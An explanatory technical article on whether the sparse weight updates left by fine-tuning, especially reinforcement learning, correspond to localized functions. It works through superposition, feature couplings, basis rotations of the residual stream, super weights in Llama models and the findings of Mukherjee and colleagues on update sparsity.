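# Sparse weight changes and sparse feature changes in fine-tuning

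## Weight updates, features and superposition

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already had longer, more general training. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, or to add a narrower skill such as solving mathematics problems. The network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has both versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see how they changed.

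Fine-tuning sometimes leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. They described such updates as "localized to a subset of the parameters", meaning the weights. But a weight is a unit of storage and not necessarily a unit of function, so this finding does not show that the new behaviour sits in the changed weights. A localization claim holds that an identified small part of the model carries a function learned in fine-tuning. If such a claim were true, researchers could study the function in that part or remove it. This could help with two goals of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues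 (2025) list in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and editing their internal mechanisms.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network represents an input as vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. A layer multiplies an incoming vector x by a weight matrix W, so the i-th output number is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j. The weight Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly the j-th input number affects the i-th output number. The network applies a nonlinear function between multiplications. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without these nonlinear functions, a stack of matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

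Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms of the residual stream, a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that runs through the whole network. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read their input from the stream through one matrix and write their output back through another. The stream itself computes nothing, and it has few dimensions for the number of neurons that write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written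 to the stream.

Fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to a weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning leaves every entry of ΔW free. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which restricts the update by freezing the original d × k matrix and training two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), with r far smaller than d or k. The update is then ΔW = BA. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B computes the whole change in the output from them. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

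Hu and colleagues report that r can be as small as one or two in GPT-3, whose matrices have up to 12,288 dimensions. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million entries, and with r = 1 LoRA trains only 24,576 numbers to update it. The update still usually changes all 151 million entries, because the entry in row i and column j of ΔW is bᵢaⱼ, which is zero only if bᵢ or aⱼ is zero.

### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

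There are thus two ways for an update to be small, and they are easily confused. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where θ⁰ and θ¹ list all n weights before and after fine-tuning and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. In practice they treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵, an allowance for the limited precision of the 16-bit format that stores them. "Unchanged" therefore includes changes below that tolerance. The measure also concerns the update alone: a model with no zero weights anywhere can have an update sparsity of 95%.

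The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from, which equals the number it writes to. Two 3 × 3 updates show that a sparse update can have higher rank than a dense one.

| Update ΔW, row by row | Entries changed | Update sparsity | Rank | Change in the output for input (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: 1 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 1 | 3 of 9 | 2/3 | 3 | (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
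| All ones: 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 | 1 | (s, s, s), with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |

The identity update alters a third of the entries but changes the output for every nonzero input. The all-ones update alters every entry, but its effect depends only on the sum of the input's components, so it doesn't change the output for (1, −1, 0) or any other input that sums to zero. The identity update becomes sparser as the matrix grows, but it always has full rank. At 4,096 × 4,096, it leaves 99.98% of the entries unchanged and has rank 4,096.

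If we describe the same two updates using new perpendicular axes, one of which points along (1, 1, 1), the all-ones matrix has a single nonzero entry, a 3, and its sparsity rises from 0 to 8/9. The identity matrix and both ranks stay the same. Update sparsity is measured in the coordinate basis, which describes a matrix by its individual stored entries, whereas rank is the same in every basis. But rank is also limited, because it counts directions without regard to what they represent.

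### Features, superposition and interference

Much of the vocabulary for what directions represent comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and models the network as representing each feature by a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction fᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the activation is the sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … . The activation is linear in the strengths, but each strength may be a nonlinear function of the input.

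If each feature had its own neuron, counting changed weights would come close to counting changed features. Superposition is one reason this fails. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions can overlap slightly. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) demonstrated this in a small ReLU network with two dimensions and five features of differing importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five as a pentagon.

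The price is interference. With directions of length one, reading the activation along fᵢ returns

aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (fᵢ·fⱼ) aⱼ

so every other active feature leaks in, in proportion to its overlap with fᵢ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through three features in a plane at 120° to one another, where each overlap is −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU wipes out the two false ones. Recovery is exact. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, which no decoder can tell apart from an input with no features at all. Cleverer arrangements do not get round the problem: for d directions in m dimensions the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane that is 1.5, exactly what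 the triangle has.

Interference means that editing a model to change one feature also disturbs others. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why features overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra may overlap simply because they rarely occur together, so the overlap is a by-product of compression. The days of the week may share a subspace because the model uses their cyclic order. An update that shifts several features at once could therefore be spilling over into unrelated features or altering a real relationship, and the number of shifted features alone is not enough to tell which.

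Superposition also offers one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. Shi and colleagues point out another: if two features lie along the axes of two neurons, a 45° rotation makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Rotating the coordinates can therefore change whether neurons are polysemantic without changing how much the feature directions overlap.

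### Where the coordinates matter

Some parts of a network have a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture or the training singles out, so that features tend to align with its axes. An elementwise nonlinearity privileges a basis because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Rotating the neurons of an MLP layer therefore generally changes what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it.

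No such operation acts on the residual stream. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse Rᵀ, changes the weights but not the model's behaviour, because the two rotations cancel. Elhage and colleagues therefore concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis.

Applying the same rotation R to the residual stream of a model and its fine-tuned version changes neither model's behavior, but it turns the update ΔW to a matrix that reads from the stream into ΔWRᵀ. In an MLP layer, each row of that matrix belongs to one neuron and each column to one coordinate of the stream. A change within one neuron's row stays within that row after the rotation, but a change to a single entry generally spreads along the whole row. The same fine-tuning can therefore produce a sparse update or a much denser one, depending on the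 choice of coordinates for the stream.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, typically 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a layer. If the model had used random directions, these values would have been spread across the coordinates. Rotating a trained model barely changed its performance, however, so the finished model did not rely on those coordinates. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, and the extreme values appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute, not those of the stream.

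They provisionally suspected Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the step for each stored weight separately. The LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which one rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and undoes the rotation. Plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The stored coordinates of a trained model are therefore not entirely arbitrary, but they may be special because of the optimizer rather than the function the model has learned.

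### Counting changes by feature

The feature coupling between an input feature f and an output feature g is gᵀWf, the sum of gᵢWᵢⱼfⱼ over all entries of the layer's weight matrix W. It measures how much f, present in the input at strength one, contributes to the layer's output along the direction g. Fine-tuning changes the coupling by gᵀΔWf, where ΔW is the weight update. A feature counts as touched by an update if the update changes at least one of its couplings by more than a stated threshold. When feature directions overlap, few updates leave any coupling exactly unchanged, so the definition needs a threshold.

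Rotating the matrix and the feature directions together leaves every coupling unchanged, so this count, unlike update sparsity, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It does depend on the threshold and the list of features. It also depends on the convention, used in gᵀWf, of reading the output feature along its own direction. Shi and colleagues allow the reading direction to differ from the feature direction, which can reduce interference.

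A large coupling need not do anything useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that when features are in superposition, the connections between them are too, and some of these are by-products of the compression. Anthropic's 2026 note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies such connections in a trained one-layer transformer, whose 2.9 million parameters expand into roughly 331 million explicit connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The token "IN" has its strongest direct output connection to "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. Finding that an update touches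 a feature therefore shows a change in geometry, but any change in behaviour has to be tested separately.

In a real model the directions f and g are unknown, and researchers commonly estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that converts each activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early paper that applied SAEs to language models. Sharkey and colleagues call a dictionary entry a "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. Researchers disagree about whether latents match the features a model uses. Some researchers look instead for components in the weights themselves.

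Researchers also disagree about what "feature" means. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would be too broad because it would include a mixture of "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, would be too narrow because a network might discover properties that humans have not. The paper leans towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but concedes that this is slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the model and for the property of the input that the component stands for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits among the candidates, and attributes the ambiguity to real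 disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The coupling gᵀWf is defined only if features are directions, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that, in some models, not every concept is represented as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. It also cautions that a model may contain several such structures for the same concept, and that researchers may have found only one of them. In that case, an update could leave the known direction unchanged and still alter how the model handles the concept.

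## A worked example: one changed weight against one changed feature

A layer with four inputs and four outputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its input features and its output features both point along these four directions:

h₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, h₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, h₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, h₄ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Each direction has length one, and any two are perpendicular. For example, h₂·h₃ = (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0. Four perpendicular features fit exactly into four dimensions, so there is no superposition. But each feature uses all four coordinates equally, so none lies along a coordinate axis.

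Write e₁ for (1, 0, 0, 0). The update ΔW = ε e₁e₁ᵀ adds ε to the top-left weight and leaves the other 15 alone. It changes the coupling from hⱼ to hᵢ by

hᵢᵀΔWhⱼ = ε (hᵢ·e₁)(e₁·hⱼ) = ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = ε/4

All four features have 1/2 in the first position, so the result is the same for every i and j, and the one changed weight changes all 16 couplings.

Now take ΔW = ε h₂h₂ᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is ε/4 if i + j is even and −ε/4 if i + j is odd, so it changes every weight. It changes the coupling from hⱼ to hᵢ by ε (hᵢ·h₂)(h₂·hⱼ), which is ε if both features are h₂ and zero otherwise.

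| Update | Weights changed | Couplings changed | Frobenius norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε e₁e₁ᵀ | 1 of 16, by ε | 16 of 16, by ε/4 | ε | 1 |
| ε h₂h₂ᵀ | 16 of 16, by ±ε/4 | 1 of 16, by ε | ε | 1 |

The two updates have the same Frobenius norm, the usual measure of a matrix's size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared changes in the couplings also add up to ε² in both cases, but the two updates distribute that total differently.

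With ε = 0.4 and the input h₃, the one-weight update adds (0.2, 0, 0, 0) to the output, which is 0.1 along each of the four output features. The other update adds nothing, because h₃ is perpendicular to h₂. With the input h₂, the one-weight update adds the same vector, while the other update adds 0.4 along h₂ alone.

Even in this small case, whether an update counts as touching a feature depends on the threshold. At a threshold of ε/10, the one-weight update touches every feature. At ε/2 it touches none, although it is as large as the update that touches h₂. In a layer of width d with features spread this evenly, changing a single weight shifts each coupling by only ε/d.

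### Three features in two dimensions

With superposition, even an update aligned with one feature acts on others. The previous section used three feature directions spaced 120° apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). The update ΔW = ε u f₁ᵀ, which reads along f₁ and writes along a direction u, maps f₁ to εu, but it also maps f₂ and f₃ to −(ε/2)u each.

Choosing a better direction to read doesn't solve this. The three feature directions sum to zero, so for any direction v, v·f₁, v·f₂ and v·f₃ also sum to zero. An update that responds to f₁ must therefore respond to at least one of the others.

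As before, a later ReLU can remove the unwanted part when only one feature is active at a time. If u is the axis of a neuron that is otherwise at zero, the neuron passes on the ε from f₁ and blocks the −ε/2 from f₂ or f₃. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as free in this case.

The effect of f₂ on the neuron is no longer harmless if f₁ and f₂ are active together, because the neuron then receives only ε/2. It also matters if something else is already holding the neuron at 1, because f₂ then lowers it to 1 − ε/2, which is still positive, so the ReLU lets the change through.

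A ReLU removes interference from negative overlaps, but not from positive ones. In the pentagon of five features, each direction overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72°, about 0.31, and the other two by about −0.81, so the neighbours' interference remains after the ReLU. Adding a constant of −0.31ε before the ReLU would cancel it, but would also cut the response to the intended feature from ε to 0.69ε.

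### Ten thousand features in 768 dimensions

Overlaps as large as 1/2 are unusual in a wide layer. For example, a layer might have 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, and 10,000 features pointing in random directions. The squared components of a unit vector sum to one, so their average is 1/768, and a typical component has size 1/√768, or about 0.036. The overlap between two random unit vectors has the same typical size, because if one vector is treated as a coordinate axis, the overlap is the other's component along it.

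An update that reads along one feature therefore responds to it about 28 times as strongly as to a typical other feature. An update to a single weight in column j responds to each feature in proportion to that feature's j-th component, which is typically 0.036 for all of them, so the update isn't selective for any feature. Overlaps between features vary by chance. Among 10,000 random directions the largest overlap is about 0.14, so the aligned update still responds to its own feature about 7 times as strongly as to the other feature that overlaps with it most.

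The number of other features that the aligned update touches depends on the threshold, so a count means little without it. Counting only couplings to the output feature that the update writes, it touches about a third of the other features, or 3,200, at a threshold of 0.036ε, between 50 and 60 at 0.1ε, and most likely none at 0.15ε.

The total interference depends on how many features are active at once. If all 10,000 are active at strength one, the reading along the target feature is 1 plus 9,999 random overlaps. The overlaps average zero, but the average square of their sum is 9,999/768, or about 13, so the interference is typically about 3.6 times as strong as the target. With only 20 other features active, the average square is 20/768, or about 0.026, and the interference has a typical strength of 0.16. The target and the interference are equally strong when about 768 other features are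 active.

If each feature is present on 0.2% of inputs, about 20 are active at a time. The aligned update changes the same couplings as before, but each coupling affects only inputs where its feature is present. With 20 active features, the single-weight update's response also has a typical strength of 0.16, but it is a sum of 20 contributions of similar size, so no single feature stands out as the target.

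Sparse activity is also the reason that training produces overlapping features at all. Elhage and colleagues compare their ReLU network with a linear one, for which the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖fᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(fⱼ·fᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the length of fᵢ is free to shrink to zero if the network drops the feature. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the price of their overlaps. In the linear network it is never worthwhile to represent more features than there are dimensions. With a ReLU and rarely active features, most of the inputs that matter contain a single feature, and the price of an overlap on such an input becomes Iⱼ ReLU(fⱼ·fᵢ + bⱼ)², where bⱼ is a learned constant. This is zero whenever the overlap is negative or the constant is negative enough to cancel it.

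These estimates are only a guide, because trained features are not random directions. In the toy models, features were often arranged so that each interfered with only a few others. For related features, such as the days of the week that Ivanov and colleagues discuss, the estimates are probably too optimistic. An update aligned with the Monday feature could easily reach the Tuesday feature at far more than 0.036.

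### What a rotation changes

The 4 × 4 example depended on features that lie diagonally to the coordinate axes. The argument is general because the choice of axes in the residual stream is arbitrary.

As we saw in the previous section, rotating the stream by R changes a matrix W that reads from it to WRᵀ, and so changes the update ΔW to ΔWRᵀ. The layer's output stays the same because RᵀR is the identity matrix, so WRᵀRx = Wx.

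Any matrix is a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where the uₖ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors and so are the vₖ. The positive numbers σₖ are the singular values, and the rank is how many there are. The rotation turns each term into σₖuₖ(Rvₖ)ᵀ, which changes the input directions but not the singular values or the rank. The couplings also stay the same, because an input feature f becomes Rf and gᵀΔWRᵀRf = gᵀΔWf.

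Rotation can alter the number of changed weights. Let R be the matrix with columns h₁ to h₄, which turns h₁ into e₁, e₁ into h₁, and h₂ into e₂. Rotating the input side turns the one-weight update ε e₁e₁ᵀ into ε e₁h₁ᵀ, which has four nonzero entries. If the output side rotates too, as it can where the layer writes to the stream, the update becomes ε h₁h₁ᵀ and all 16 weights change. The same two-sided rotation turns ε h₂h₂ᵀ into ε e₂e₂ᵀ, which changes a single weight. The two updates have exchanged weight counts, but the first still changes 16 couplings and the second still changes one.

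If the input and output axes can be rotated freely, a d × d update of rank r can change as few as r weights or as many as d². Aligning the axes with the vectors uₖ and vₖ gives the minimum, because a matrix of rank r has at least r nonzero entries. A rank-one update in 768 dimensions can therefore change anywhere from 1 to 589,824 weights.

When sparsity is measured with a tolerance, such as Mukherjee and colleagues' 10⁻⁵, a rotation can hide a change completely. Suppose a single weight changes by 0.001 and a rotation on both sides spreads the change evenly over the matrix. Each entry then changes by 0.001/768, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. This is below the tolerance, so the measured update sparsity is 100%, as if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The next section describes an experiment that rotates trained models.

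Engineers already use such rotations. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated Llama 2 models before rounding their weights and activations to 4 bits. Its rotations are built from Hadamard matrices, which contain only +1 and −1 up to a common factor. The four directions h₁ to h₄ are the columns of a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix. The rotation left the models' output unchanged and removed the extreme activations that make rounding difficult. After rounding, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its accuracy on tests without task-specific training, and the small loss came from the rounding.

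### Where the rotation argument stops

One condition of the argument is that the token embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix share the same R, as *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, points out.

Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each layer, which divides the activation by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation doesn't change the length, so it can be applied before or after the division with the same result. The order generally does matter for the gains, because they scale each coordinate separately. We can avoid this problem by folding the gains into the next weight matrix, replacing W with WD, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains. The remaining normalization then scales all directions equally.

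Folding can change the count of changed weights. If fine-tuning changes only one gain, which is a single stored number, a whole column of WD changes after folding.

LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *KroQuant* (2026) tests the effect of rotation by rotating the input, normalizing it, rotating it back, and comparing the result with ordinary normalization. The largest deviation was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm. However, the subtraction is a fixed matrix multiplication, and Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* how to absorb it into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves only an RMSNorm, so rotations work again.

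Rotating the neurons inside an MLP layer generally changes what the layer computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore could not merge a rotation of the neurons' activations into the preceding weights and had to compute it each time the model ran. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the two remaining ways to change the weights without changing the layer's output. The neurons can be reordered if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. With a ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and added constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

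Neither operation turns a zero into a nonzero entry, so on the neuron side of a matrix the number of changed weights is a property of the network, apart from the effect of a fixed tolerance. Rescaling does alter the singular values of the update, so they aren't always the safer measure. An attention head allows more changes of this kind, because there is no nonlinearity between its value matrix and its output matrix. Any invertible matrix can be multiplied into one if its inverse is multiplied into the other. This preserves the rank of an update to either matrix, but not its singular values or its number of changed weights.

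A sparse edit can also be narrow in terms of features. If the features of the 4 × 4 layer were e₁ to e₄, the update ε e₁e₁ᵀ would change one weight and one coupling. Parts of image-recognition networks come close to this. For example, Elhage and colleagues cite neurons in InceptionV1 that respond specifically to curves.

In a transformer's MLP layer, the alignment usually holds on at most one side, input or output. Suppose a neuron is dedicated to a single feature and fine-tuning changes one of its incoming weights. On the output side, the edit affects only that neuron's feature, but on the input side the changed weight multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream, to which nearly every feature contributes. To make the neuron respond more to one particular residual-stream feature f, fine-tuning would have to add a multiple of fᵀ to the neuron's whole row of weights.

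Partial alignment lies in between. If each of 10,000 features used only 10 of the 768 coordinates, about 130 features would use each coordinate on average, and changing one weight that reads that coordinate would not affect the other 9,870. How many features a sparse update affects therefore depends on the model and has to be measured.

### The super weight

The arithmetic so far concerns small changes, but a single weight can also have a very large effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model could no longer produce sensible text. The weight is in the output matrix of layer 2's MLP and connects neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream.

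| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, its activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better. The 7,000 weights in the second row are the largest in the model, excluding the super weight, and some are larger than it. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" doubled and the probability of a comma rose tenfold.

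Removing the weight damages the model partly by shrinking one activation. Coordinate 3968 of the MLP's output is a sum over all the neurons, but neuron 7003's activation and the weight that multiplies it are both extreme, so their product dominates the sum and makes the coordinate's value huge. Later layers add to the residual stream without overwriting this value, so it persists through the model at the same place and size, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight reduced the value by 75%.

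Later work explains what such values do. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight is in layer 1 and connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the same neuron and coordinate. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention doesn't average its representation with others, which makes that representation statistically distinct. Neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later tokens. Most of the neuron's output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the super weight.

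By the next layer, after normalization, coordinate 2533 of the first token is 263 times the average size of that token's coordinates. The token's representation is now almost the same vector whatever the first word was. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to it, an effect called an attention sink. In earlier explanations, the sink receives attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Li and colleagues regard these explanations as compatible with theirs.

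Several results suggest that removing the super weight disrupts one function with wide effects rather than many functions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the extreme activations in Qwen3-4B arise in a single layer and then point in nearly the same direction for all the inputs they compared. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary triggers these activations when placed first in the text. They describe the resulting vectors as implicit parameters, constants that many heads use. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token prevents attention sinks at every depth. On this evidence, one trigger produces one signal that many heads depend on.

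The restoration experiment complicates that answer. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the extreme activation by hand, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The recovery is smaller when measured by prediction error, the logarithm of perplexity, where only about a tenth of the increase disappears. Most of the damage must have come from something other than the loss of the extreme activation. The super weight multiplies neuron 7003's output at every token, so removing it also changes the representations of tokens that have no extreme activation. It is unknown whether those smaller changes belong to the same function. The attention sink is a good explanation of part of the effect, but nobody has yet explained the rest.

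In either case, we can't conclude that the ability to write text is stored in this weight, because a trained model can depend completely on a mechanism that another model doesn't need. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with an extra normalization after each layer's computation, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Attention sinks were about as common as before, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

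The number of weights that must change to remove this connection depends on the coordinates. Llama-7B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. In a copy of the model rotated with a Hadamard matrix, removing the same connection would mean changing 4,096 weights, each by 1/64 of the original amount, and no single weight would stand out in this way. Neuron 7003 would still write strongly along one direction. This direction probably coincides with a stored coordinate because of the optimizer, as with the extreme values in the previous section. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports further support for that view.

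Singular values would not have revealed the super weight either. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) kept only the largest singular values of the matrix that contains Llama-2-7B's super weight. The approximation needed a rank of at least 1,500 to recover that weight, because the weight contributes almost nothing to the matrix's overall magnitude. Although rank and singular values don't depend on the rotation, they don't measure how much a weight matters for behaviour.

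Yu and colleagues found the super weights of two instruction-tuned models at the same positions as in the originals, so training had not moved them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested directly whether super weights are a natural place for fine-tuning to act. They first repeated the removal at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, for example, perplexity rose from 13 to nearly 48,000. In five other models they removed the two largest weights instead and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal, but the evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues had located super weights by the activations they produce and had already noted that they need not be the largest weights.

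They then trained OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions while freezing all but a few weights. Before this training, the model scored 60.7%. Training only the top 100 to 8,192 weights in their ranking of super weights by size reduced the score to about 25%, which is what guessing would score. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised it to 64.2%, and a rank-8 LoRA update to those matrices raised it to 68.8%. The random positions had only one run, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the model did learn something from a sparse update at positions that were not chosen for their importance.

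## Reinforcement learning updates: few weights, nearly full rank

Reinforcement learning often produces sparse updates even when every weight is free to change. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this by comparing publicly available models from before and after reinforcement learning. They count two kinds of method as reinforcement learning. Some, such as GRPO, have the model generate several answers to a question and reward the better ones. Others learn from a fixed set of judged answers. DPO uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO uses single answers marked as good or bad. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce example answers.

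| Training method | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek Math 7B | 68.5% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Three models | 6% to 15% |

Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek Math and Eurus are at opposite ends of the range of update sparsity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's update was sparse even after more than 8,000 training steps, so short training doesn't explain the sparsity.

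The changes were spread across the layers. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined matrix by matrix, nearly every matrix had about the same update sparsity, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In four models, the update matrices had a mean rank between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

Reinforcement learning itself is probably not the cause either. Supervised fine-tuning of one model on its own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO left less than 8% unchanged in another model trained on answers unlike its own. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training text is close to what the model would already write, since such text requires little change.

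The figures also depend on the tolerance. Lowering it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ raises the share of weights counted as changed in the KTO model from 4% to 28%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a much higher tolerance, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that measure, reinforcement learning changed no weights in a 14-billion-parameter model.

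Many updates are too small to change a weight's value in 16-bit storage. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. The number of changed weights therefore also depends on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same per step in 32-bit storage.

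### The case for a real subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change is enough to match full training. They first trained a model in full and recorded which weights changed. They then retrained the original model with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of the weights that had not changed to zero at every step. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 40.3% after full training and 41.9% after restricted training. With PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 69.8% after full training and 72.2% after restricted training.

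The final weights of the restricted and full runs also agreed to within 10⁻⁵ at 94.0% of positions for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and to within 10⁻⁴ at all positions.

They also compared which weights changed in separate runs from the same starting model. The overlap expected by chance is the share of all weights that the other run changed.

| Difference between runs A and B | A's changed weights that B also changed | Chance | B's changed weights that A also changed | Chance |
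|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

These results are serious evidence that the changed weights form a unit, because mostly the same weights change each time and training only those weights is enough. The choice of coordinates isn't arbitrary either, since Adam and the MLP neurons both give particular axes a special role. So training could pick out a set of weights that also matters to the network's function.

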